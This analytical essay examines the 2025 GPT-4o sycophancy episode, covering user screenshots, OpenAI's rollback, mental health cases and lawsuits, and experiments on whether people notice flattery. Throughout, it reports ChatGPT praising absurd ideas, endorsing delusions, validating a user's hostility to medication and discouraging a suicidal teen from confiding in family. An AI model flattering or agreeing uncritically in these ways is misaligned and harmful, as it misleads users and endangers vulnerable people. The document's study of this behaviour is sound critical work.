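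A single screenshot could show both the question and the answer, and a reader could take it in within seconds. Some of the most serious reports did not fit in one screenshot. VentureBeat mentions a user who needed several to show a conversation that ended in what the user called an endorsement of terrorism. In *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone listed the top-ranking Reddit complaints of the previous 12 hours. One Reddit user had written in a post title that GPT-4o accepted them as a prophet "in less than 6 messages".

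The case of the friend with relationship trouble was even harder to show in a screenshot. Readers could not know whether the couple should break up, so even a full transcript would not have shown whether the advice was sycophantic. Screenshots were much better suited to showing open flattery and absurd endorsements than uncritical agreement about a plausible decision.

Exaggeration made the fault visible even to people who had no opinion of the user's idea. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that sycophancy reduces trust if it is too obvious. Know Your Meme quotes only ChatGPT's reply from the "deep" post, so readers there can't compare the praise with the remark that prompted it. The tone was enough to make the post work, because people who had been using ChatGPT as a tool did not expect it to call them "Dude" or write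 "BRO. YES. OH MY GOD."

Repetition probably helped too. Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, compared the update to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985. New Coke did well in taste tests, but customers rejected it when they drank a full serving. In a post that Nolan quotes, Piper guessed that flattery wins side-by-side comparisons but becomes too much when every answer contains it. Her guess fits the users' complaints well but OpenAI's A/B test less well, since people in that test had the chance to tire of the April version but came back to it more often.

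### Could anyone reproduce it?

Short prompts made it easy to join in. A reader who doubted the cereal example could invent another bad business and have an answer in less than a minute. While the update was live, the software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that it had become easy to convince the model that its user was the smartest or funniest human in the world.

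Particular replies were harder to reproduce. Del Valle reports in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge entered the text about medication and radio signals and got a more measured response. The difference may have arisen because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary, or because ChatGPT could draw on each user's saved memories and custom instructions. The article also appeared after Altman's post of 27 April, so the editor may already have been using the corrected system prompt. One person on the developer forum found GPT-4o much the same after the update, only chattier.

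Not every prompt was short. The "shit on a stick" reply refers to product names, safety and positioning, which suggests that the user had written a detailed pitch. Whiton's question was brief but asked about "our conversations", and ChatGPT may have drawn on earlier ones. Those would not justify an estimate of 130 to 145, but a stranger typing the same words would not have been running quite the same test.

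People could reproduce the general behaviour. Posts from hundreds of users trying different prompts were stronger evidence than any single post, because an innocent explanation for one reply would not cover the others. The posts still couldn't show how often ChatGPT flattered people, since users who got a sensible answer had little reason to share it.

### A sudden change with a date and an owner

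The April version reached everyone within two days, so regular users could compare it with what they remembered from earlier in the week. The post about the relationship advice made that comparison explicitly. An X user said their sister, who has no technical background, had messaged them that ChatGPT was validating everything and that she was having trouble trusting it. Because so many people got the change at once, they could also confirm each other's impressions. The user who started the forum thread began by asking whether anyone else had noticed a difference.

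The March version caused much less fuss, although Future Perfect's *When an AI tells you you're perfect* notes that it already had a reputation for excessive flattery. A new release probably would not have drawn as much attention as April's did unless its flattery was as blatant. Two updates are too few to be sure, especially since complaints about the March version may have prepared people to notice the flattery in April.

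The slang word "glazing", which many younger users already knew, gave the complaint a short, rude name that made jokes quicker to write and the story easier to headline. Altman used it too, and headline writers soon followed. But users did not need the word to notice the behaviour. None of the six Reddit titles listed on the developer forum contains it. In one, the poster asks whether ChatGPT is "love bombing" them, and another includes the words "I have no words". The X user who described the sister's complaint as glazing added that this was "not her language".

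It also helped that users could blame a single company rather than chatbots in general. Altman's announcement of an improved personality drew 3.3 million views in three days, and every silly screenshot seemed to contradict it. Because the complaints were about an update with a known date, reversing it was an obvious remedy.

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's former interim chief, thought this framing was too narrow. In posts quoted by VentureBeat, he argued that sycophancy was the inevitable result of shaping chatbots' personalities with A/B tests, and that the same thing was happening with Microsoft Copilot. Carro likewise told CNN that all current models were sycophantic to some degree. They may well have been right about the industry, but people shared examples from the one bad update.

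### What well-known critics added

Prominent people helped spread the story, though they did not start it. Altman first admitted the problem in a reply to a user who had said that GPT-4o felt like a "yes-man". Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reposted a screenshot of the Reddit complaint about relationship advice and warned that AI could manipulate people. His post gave the complaint an AI executive's endorsement and brought it to his followers on X.

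Late on Sunday, a day after the "deep" post began circulating, Shear warned that companies were training models to please people at all costs. OpenAI had decided on the rollback by the end of that day, so the warning probably affected the press coverage more than the decision.

Altman's own posts were the most useful evidence for reporters. His reply about glazing had 1.1 million views in three days, and his longer admission on Sunday had 1.9 million in one day. Reporters usually have to establish that a product is faulty before they can say so, which is slow work when the evidence is screenshots from strangers. Altman, the chief executive, had confirmed the fault in public, in a phrase that made a good headline. Willison wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already been in touch about the story.

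### Why jokes and alarm travelled together

Research on sharing helps explain why people passed on both the alarming screenshots and the funny ones. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied every *New York Times* article published over three months for *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012) and found that readers were more likely to share those that evoked awe, anger or anxiety, all arousing emotions. Sadness, which tends to make people less active, made sharing less likely. The pattern held when they controlled for how surprising, interesting or useful an article was, and further experiments showed that the emotions themselves affected sharing.

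The screenshots about medication could provoke both anger at OpenAI and anxiety about vulnerable users. However, the study examined newspaper articles rather than screenshots, and it found that positive articles spread more than negative ones overall. It also explains the alarm better than it explains the jokes.

A theory of humour fills part of that gap. In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren propose that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. In their five experiments on moral violations, published in 2010, people who saw an act as both wrong and not wrong were more likely to find it funny. According to McGraw, a violation can seem harmless if people don't care much about the rule, if the event seems distant or unreal, or if there is an innocent way to interpret it.

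ChatGPT broke the same rule in the cereal and medication examples by approving of something it should have questioned. The cereal café reply was harmless because nobody stood to lose anything and the person asking was in on the joke. The medication reply could have done harm, since the user might have been psychotic. Readers who took that prompt to be staged still had some distance from it, though, and the experiments found that amusement can accompany disgust. The same screenshot could therefore strike one reader as a joke and another as a warning, and both had a reason to share it.

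Users also shared practical advice alongside the jokes and complaints. On 27 April, a Reddit user posted a prompt that was supposed to make GPT-4o "go cold". Berger and Milkman's finding that useful content spreads would apply to this prompt. AI Synthesizer reproduces what is probably the same text, under the name "Absolute Mode". It bans emojis and hype, and tells the model not to copy the user's mood. It also tells the model to address the user's "underlying cognitive tier, which exceeds surface language", so people who used the prompt were still asking ChatGPT to assume they were smarter than they sounded.

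## Was milder flattery noticed before and after the rollback?

The March version offers a rough test of whether users can get a company to correct flattery that isn't absurd. It had the same maker and many of the same users as the April version, and apparently a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI ran it for four weeks before the April version, then for another hundred days from the end of the rollback until GPT-5 launched on 7 August. Users complained before the April version, and some journalists were sceptical after the rollback, but OpenAI did not withdraw the March version either time.

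OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the April update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Inferring this from the size of the outcry would be circular, because the comparison is meant to explain the outcry. Nobody seems to have published measurements of both versions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Four weeks of complaints

Sam Altman credited the March version with "really big strides", according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users*. Paying users got it immediately, and free users were due to get it over the next few weeks. At least one journalist who covered the launch had not yet noticed a change, as the title of TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4o just got better, although I’m yet to notice a difference* shows. That was a first impression, and people may take longer to notice flattery than faster or more accurate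 answers.

People had noticed the flattery three weeks later. On 18 April, Craig Weiss wrote on X that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met" and would validate anything Weiss said. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reports the fix Altman had promised and reproduces Weiss's post alongside others from 27 and 28 April. Weiss posted six days before the April version began rolling out, so at least one complaint the press used against that version was about an earlier one.

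*ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), published on 22 April, traced the complaints to the update of 27 March. It relayed a report by the technology site Ars Technica and mentioned Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. Some users found ChatGPT relentlessly chipper or "cheesy", and others objected that it didn't push back on even their worst ideas, so users had noticed uncritical agreement as well as the gushing tone. The threads drew a smaller audience than the "deep" post of 26 April, which got 26,000 upvotes in two days, but many people still agreed that ChatGPT flattered them.

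The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge had also raised the subject before what it called "the storm". In an essay on AI companions, it argued that people say they want honesty but really want "honesty-disguised adulation", and that OpenAI knew this. The essay was more a forecast of the company's strategy than a report on how the March version behaved.

None of this should have surprised OpenAI. Crouse recalls that in February, members of its model behavior team told The Verge they meant to get rid of "empty praise" and make ChatGPT less of a "people pleaser". OpenAI released the March version about a month later and, after four weeks of complaints about it, released an April version that flattered more. Altman did not concede that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic until 27 April, when the April version was already an embarrassment.

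The complaints may have helped prompt OpenAI to start measuring sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was already working on tests for it when it released the April version, but they don't say what prompted the work. If the complaints did contribute, the work still began too late to affect that release.

### A hundred days after the rollback

After the rollback, the CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that the idea could be explored metaphorically, but that no evidence supported any human being a literal deity. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered more bluntly, beginning with "Nah". ChatGPT's reply was much better than its encouragement of the self-declared god and prophet a few days earlier. But Stewart had tested one of the most notorious failures of the previous week, and a model that declines to call someone a god can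 still approve of every plausible plan a user proposes.

Wilkins was much less satisfied, and wrote two weeks after the update that there was "little evidence that anything was actually fixed". In Wilkins's main example, ChatGPT told the musician who feigned a paranoid break that relatives who had urged medication were waging "an active campaign of control and cruelty". That goes well beyond a cheerful tone, but the conversation is undated and may have been with the April version, so it doesn't show whether the rollback worked.

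Adler was still asking on 8 May whether OpenAI had really fixed ChatGPT. At the end of July, Georgetown Law said there was some evidence that the problem persisted. It offered the general point that sycophancy affects the whole industry and experts' warning that a more skilful kind would be harder to detect, but no test of the restored model. It also quoted the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who thought a full solution would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models, not "a quick fix". It left open how OpenAI had told users that some of the replies they received had been tuned in ways that raised safety concerns.

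OpenAI's vague description of the restored model can't have helped people judge it. Anyone who read the release notes could have worked out that the "previous" version was the one from 27 March, then found the old complaints by searching. But users who heard that the company had withdrawn the sycophantic ChatGPT had little reason to look.

On 27 April, Claire Vo made a similar complaint on X about GPT-4.1, which OpenAI then offered only to developers. In the post, which Entrepreneur also reproduces, she called the model "WAY too cheery" and said "you really have to bully it to be critical". On 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users "by popular demand". One person's complaint proves little about the model, but OpenAI had promised twelve days earlier to explain the known limitations of its updates, and its announcement didn't mention any such limitation.

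OpenAI could act quickly without public pressure when its own systems detected a problem. On 6 June it announced that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini less than a week old, because automated monitoring had found that its content filters were flagging more replies or requests. A rise in content flags is a different fault from flattery and easier to count. Still, the case suggests that catching milder faults depended on having an automatic measure of them, which OpenAI's launch process lacked for sycophancy in April.

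### What OpenAI measured in August

On 7 August, as OpenAI began to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, it published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests. The report compares GPT-5's sycophancy with that of "the most recent GPT-4o model". This was almost certainly the March version, which OpenAI had restored in April, because the release notes list no newer GPT-4o. It differed slightly from the product people had used in early April because OpenAI had also adjusted the system prompt.

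OpenAI first gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, on a scale where lower is better. Its direct replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. OpenAI then looked at a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with users. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

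OpenAI doesn't define the scale for these scores, so 0.145 does not mean that one reply in seven was sycophantic. The results from real traffic show only relative changes. A fall of 69% could be from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a reward signal based on a sycophancy score. If the tests used similar scoring, GPT-5 had in effect been trained for what they measured. OpenAI gave no figure for the April version, so the card can't show how much milder the March version was.

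The restored version still had a lot of room for improvement, since by OpenAI's own count its next model cut detectable sycophancy in ordinary use by more than two-thirds. The improvement came from new training, not from another change to the system prompt. The outcry over the April version probably contributed, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the main lesson OpenAI took from the episode was that it urgently needed sycophancy tests. Complaints about the strong flattery may have helped to reduce the mild kind, but only after another three months.

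Even an improvement this large would have been hard for one person to see, though a company could measure it with a large random sample. Suppose that 10% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic and 3.1% of GPT-5's were. These rates are invented, apart from the 69% fall between them. A user who read 20 replies from each model and recognized every case would have an 88% chance of finding at least one sycophantic reply from GPT-4o and a 47% chance of finding one from GPT-5. Many users would therefore have found flattery from both models and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

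### The mental health cases

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Altman asked several colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before.

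It is hard to blame the March version for these emails, because OpenAI released it on 27 March, and only to paying users at first. Emails that arrived in March must have been about its first five days or, more likely in many cases, an older version of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame a series of updates, not a single one. Still, the emails show that something worrying had begun well before the April version.

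The messages to Altman also show a weakness in relying on users to report flattery. The people who wrote them were impressed by the chatbot and wanted its makers to know. Someone who believes the praise sees no fault to report, unlike the annoyed users who could upvote each other's complaints on Reddit.

The *New York Times* eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a young mother from Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and that he should warn national security agencies. Some of these people used ChatGPT for many hours every day, so their false beliefs had time to grow.

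This count includes only cases that reporters found, so it can't give a rate, and the true number could be much higher. Some of these people might have had a crisis without ChatGPT, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not sort the cases by version. They place the harm "throughout this spring and summer". The March version was the default from the end of April until GPT-5 replaced it in August, so many of the conversations in those months were probably with it. That is a reason to take milder sycophancy seriously, but it doesn't show that the March version was more dangerous than the models before it.

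OpenAI had no better count at the time. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The estimate covers a later period and does not establish what caused the symptoms. But at such a low rate, a problem could affect hundreds of thousands of people without nearly everyone else seeing it.

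In the autumn of 2024, before the March version existed, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more.

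There is firmer evidence that GPT-4o handled such conversations worse than it had to. In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-5 and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said GPT-5 gave advice suited to the user's symptoms, while GPT-4o had tended to recommend a crisis line. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

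### The lawsuits

The case of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, best separates the versions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the April version, so that version had no part in his death. The March version was available for at most the last two weeks of his life, and his conversations about suicide may have begun before its release. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, though this did not establish that ChatGPT caused his death.

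On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that tracks corporate misconduct, which summarized an Associated Press report. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. The allegation appears to concern GPT-4o's original release in May 2024, not the Model Behavior team's objections to HH a year later.

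More suits followed in 2026. In July, a man with bipolar disorder sued over his suicide attempt, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, and the attorneys general of eight states brought separate but coordinated cases the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' accusations resemble claims the states had recently settled with Meta, so flattery is at most part of what the states object to.

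By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs mostly allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which would make OpenAI responsible for a defective product even if it had been careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law would not apply. The families respond that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

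The number of lawsuits doesn't measure the harm from the March version. One of the 33 lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and romanticized death. According to the complaint, Habib first expressed suicidal thoughts in late March 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026), so those last conversations must have been with a newer model. If the allegations are true, the danger did not end with the March version or with GPT-4o.

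### Why the comparison isn't clean

The April version flattered users more than the March version did, but it also came out after four weeks of complaints had shown some users and reporters what to look for. Without those earlier complaints, the April outcry might have been smaller or slower. To that extent, comparing the two reactions understates how noticeable the milder flattery was, because noticing it in March helped people notice the flattery in April.

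OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's memory in April, a feature Willison (2025) had been "very suspicious" of. The expansion might explain why Weiss found ChatGPT "suddenly" worse three weeks after the March update, or the update may have only just reached some users. But memory can't easily explain why the outcry ended, because the restored March version had it too.

The fall in attention after the apology matters more. OpenAI had told users that it had fixed the fault, and journalists had already covered it. Users who had just used the April version for several days may also have found the March version restrained by comparison. Fewer complaints in May and June would therefore not show that people failed to notice the flattery that remained. This problem doesn't affect the weeks before the April version, when nobody had yet apologized and many users were already complaining.

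OpenAI also had more to lose by rolling back the March version. It had run the April version for only a few days and had its predecessor ready, whereas undoing the March version would have meant giving up gains in mathematics, science and coding that users had come to rely on. So OpenAI's failure to withdraw the March version doesn't prove that the complaints were weak in themselves, because they may only have been too weak to outweigh those losses.

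The decision on the last weekend of April avoids several of these difficulties, because OpenAI was choosing between versions at a single moment, with the same public attention, memory feature and complaints. The pressure was enough to make OpenAI withdraw the April version, along with the improvements in science and mathematics it had advertised two days before, but not the March version, which the company kept for its gains in the same subjects.

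## Do people notice flattery when it is mild, and does noticing help?

If few people complained about the March version in May and June 2025, users may have missed its flattery, or noticed it and not minded. Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers control how sycophantic each chatbot is and can ask people what they noticed. None of the experiments below used the March or April version, so they are only indirect evidence about the episode. Their results suggest that people often fail to notice agreement when it is politely worded, and tend to like it. A warning makes them trust the chatbot slightly less but does not clearly protect their judgment.

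### A chatbot that agreed with students' mistakes

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two small machine-learning programs, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each. Every student worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. Nobody told them that the chatbots differed.

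Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model inferred what the student believed about the program and whether that belief was mistaken, and passed this on to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot had no further instructions and usually corrected the mistake. The other was instructed to be sycophantic and usually endorsed the mistake. When a question contained no mistake, the two were about equally accurate.

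The experiment therefore tested uncritical agreement rather than open flattery. Both chatbots were pleasant, and an example of how the less sycophantic one talked begins "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions".

Bo and colleagues scored each repair on a scale where 0% was the broken program's performance and 100% was its performance with every planted error fixed. On average, students reached 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The scores varied so widely that some students who used the sycophantic chatbot must have made their programs worse.

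In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five had noticed one but put it down to something else, such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything like sycophancy, for example that one chatbot had simply validated their ideas. (The paper's headline figure, that 71% did not notice, combines the first 12 students with the next five.)

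The students noticed some of the effects. They gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher ratings for suggesting alternative ideas, and they felt more engaged and more successful when using it. But they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Several blamed themselves when the sycophantic chatbot did worse. One thought their own questions had been uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Those are reasonable guesses, since it is hard to tell from a single conversation whether a chatbot is going along with a user's mistake or just answering a badly chosen question.

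Knowing about sycophancy in general did not seem to help much. Twelve students described everyday chatbots contradicting themselves to keep agreeing with the user. According to the paper's lists of participants, four of those 12 recognized sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12.

One student even rated the less sycophantic chatbot's reliability as low because it had corrected them. The chatbot had correctly said that the income program was overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training examples instead of general patterns. The student believed that it wasn't and ignored the advice. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may mistake a correction for an error.

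The study included only 24 students, all from one university, so the exact percentages mean little. The performance gap is also probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the extra model gave the less sycophantic chatbot unusual help spotting mistakes, and the researchers encouraged students to state their theories when they asked questions.

The study's limits could make noticing look either less or more common than it is. Fifteen minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot, and many students who at first reported no difference could name small ones when pressed. But unlike most ChatGPT users, the students had used two versions within an hour and a half and had an interviewer asking them to compare the two, which made differences easier to notice.

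### How regular users catch it

Some people do notice sycophancy without a researcher's help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes four ways that users of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit detected it. The paper uses the same posts, from July to December 2025, as *AI Sycophancy*. The researchers found them by searching for words such as "flattery", "praise" and "sycophantic", so the posts show how people detect sycophancy but not how many do.

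The easiest way to notice flattery is to look for stock phrases. Users learned to distrust replies that opened with "Beautiful", "Perfect" or "Fantastic", or that called a question phenomenal. Some also saw the closing offer that begins "Would you like me to" as an attempt to please them and keep them talking. Users can spot fawning this way, but not uncritical agreement, and a company can remove the phrases without making the advice more candid.

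Other users tested ChatGPT on things they already knew, such as the quality of their own writing, or gave it ideas they knew to be flawed. These tests can catch uncritical agreement, but only on subjects where the user needs advice least. A student in Bo and colleagues' experiment similarly said that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field you know well, but that the task was too unfamiliar.

A third group compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots, search engines or books. Some reported that Claude or Gemini had criticized work that ChatGPT praised. One user recommended checking at least three independent sources. Comparing answers works on unfamiliar subjects too, but it takes time and may fail if the other chatbots are also sycophantic.

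Finally, users noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself. One listed reversals on dental care, medicine, cars and current events, and concluded that the system was built to agree with the user. Reversals are good evidence of sycophancy if they follow changes in the user's stated opinion. But chatbots also make ordinary mistakes and give different answers to the same question, so a contradiction alone doesn't show sycophancy.

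Users also compared new versions of ChatGPT with their memories of older ones, which can be badly wrong. In the researchers' paraphrase, one user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and free of sycophancy, and versions after May as overly agreeable. This is nearly the reverse of what happened. OpenAI withdrew the April release for flattery and later replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model.

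The user may have meant the March version, which was the default for most of April but was also in use from May to August. Or the user may have missed the faulty update. One mistaken recollection is not enough to show how common such mistakes are, but it does show that a user's memory is weak evidence about a gradual change, even when the user is attentive enough to post about sycophancy.

### What flattered people think of the chatbot

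People who do not recognize sycophancy may think better of the chatbot because of it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read a dilemma from a Reddit forum where users judge who was at fault, and imagined they had posted it themselves. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read a chatbot's reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum.

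In the second experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

In both experiments, people trusted the approving chatbot more. They rated its competence and reliability 6% higher in the first experiment and 8% higher in the second, and its honesty and goodwill 6% and 9% higher. They also rated its replies 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. After the live chats, its users felt more certain that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends.

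Cheng and colleagues asked participants for written impressions of the chatbot, but not whether it had flattered them. Participants described the approving chatbot with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This may be one reason the chatbot seemed fair, since someone who has just told their own side of a quarrel will find it hard to notice that the other side is missing.

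Friendliness explains little of this. In the first experiment, the researchers also made some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine, which made no difference to how right people felt. The friendly style did improve ratings of the chatbot's honesty and goodwill, but this benefit shrank or disappeared when the reply also took the reader's side. People may find warmth and approval together suspicious, although the effect was modest.

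Both experiments are limited because they compared flattery only with blame. Many people would distrust a chatbot that called their behaviour unjustified, which may explain some of the 6% to 9% difference in trust. A chatbot that weighed both sides might have earned as much trust as the approving one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a gentler alternative. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with three sets of instructions and with none. The "objective" instructions were to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully when it had reason to. The mildly sycophantic instructions were to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic instructions were to agree even against its own knowledge and back down whenever challenged.

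These instructions strongly affected the model's accuracy when a user argued with it. Naveed and Fain asked each version factual questions and then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a different answer. At the end, the objective version was still right on 82% of questions, the default on 60%, the mildly sycophantic version on 45% and the strongly sycophantic one on 9%. On a general knowledge test without this pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54%.

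The researchers then had 200 people each talk with one of the versions about three policies: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than each of the others, and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the default. Ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the default.

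People rated a version that gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure no worse than the ordinary model. They had little chance to catch the chatbot abandoning a fact, because the policy questions had no correct answers. Each person also used only one version, as most ChatGPT users do at any given time, so they had nothing to compare it with. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences in the ratings.

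Naveed and Fain also did not ask people whether the chatbot flattered them, so equal ratings could mean that people missed the extra sycophancy or that they saw it and didn't care. The low ratings for the objective version are ambiguous too, because people may have disliked its brisk manner more than its disagreement. Its instructions were to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the sycophantic versions were instructed to be warm.

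Candour did not always produce better results, either. In a companion study, 198 people wrote two emails with feedback from one of the four chatbot versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. These writers probably made fewer mistakes for a sycophantic chatbot to endorse, because complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones is much easier than repairing an unfamiliar program.

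### What onlookers object to

The division of sycophancy into obsequiousness and uncritical agreement comes from research on people who read other people's conversations with chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure sycophancy on subjects such as relationships and moral dilemmas, where nobody can check the chatbot against a correct answer. They began with 30 statements drawn from dictionaries and earlier research. Across three studies, 877 people each read one conversation and rated how well such statements described the chatbot.

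The researchers then looked for groups of statements that readers tended to rate alike. They kept eight statements in three groups, which they named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In the second and third studies, with 291 and 295 readers, they also compared the ratings for each group with the reader's opinion of the chatbot. The table gives both results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive figure means the two ratings rose together, and a figure near zero means they were unrelated.

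| Part of sycophancy | What readers saw in the chatbot | Correlation with trust | Correlation with willingness to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | It supported the user's view and did not disagree or question assumptions | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | It flattered too much, was eager to please and tried to win the user's favour | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
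| Excitement | It was enthusiastic and seemed excited to talk to the user | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

Readers noticed the agreement. In the second study, half the conversations came from a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter, and half from one instructed to challenge the user. Readers rated each for uncritical agreement on a five-point scale, giving the first chatbot an average of 4.5 and the second 2.7. But readers who saw more agreement did not trust the chatbot any less.

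Agreement may even have increased trust. Readers who saw a lot of agreement usually saw a lot of flattery too, which could have hidden this effect. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that among readers who gave equal ratings for obsequiousness, trust rose slightly with agreement (a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies).

The correlations do not prove that flattery caused the distrust. The same reader gave both ratings, and someone who already distrusted a chatbot might have been quicker to call its warmth flattery. The sycophantic conversations were also fairly extreme, so readers might not spot milder flattery as easily. The researchers did not vary flattery and agreement separately, and the two tend to change together when researchers simply ask a model to be more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a set of experiments that rated the two separately,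 found this pattern in every task.

Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be harder to notice for the person receiving it than for an outsider. People usually think that what they say makes sense, so a chatbot that agrees with them seems merely correct. An outsider has no such reason to accept the praise. The researchers leave this question for future work, since everyone in their studies was an outsider.

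If they are right, it helps explain what happened in April 2025, though this is an inference from separate studies and no one has tested it. When someone posts a screenshot of a flattering reply, people who weren't the ones being flattered get to judge it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received approval, or imagined receiving it, trusted the chatbot more. Strangers reading a post on Reddit are more like Rehani and colleagues' readers, who had no stake in the conversation and trusted a chatbot less when its flattery was obvious. Those readers did not penalize agreement on its own. Sharing screenshots should therefore put much more pressure on a company to remove open flattery than quiet agreement.

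The popularity of the "deep" post in April 2025 is consistent with this inference but doesn't establish it. Screenshots on Reddit usually have mocking titles, and their readers have chosen to follow a forum about ChatGPT, whereas the readers in the experiments were paid to rate a conversation presented without comment. The people in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment were also observers who only read a reply, yet they trusted the approving one more. If the inference holds, what matters is probably whose side the reader takes, not whether the reader typed the question. A direct test would compare ratings of the same conversation by the person who took part in it and by strangers.

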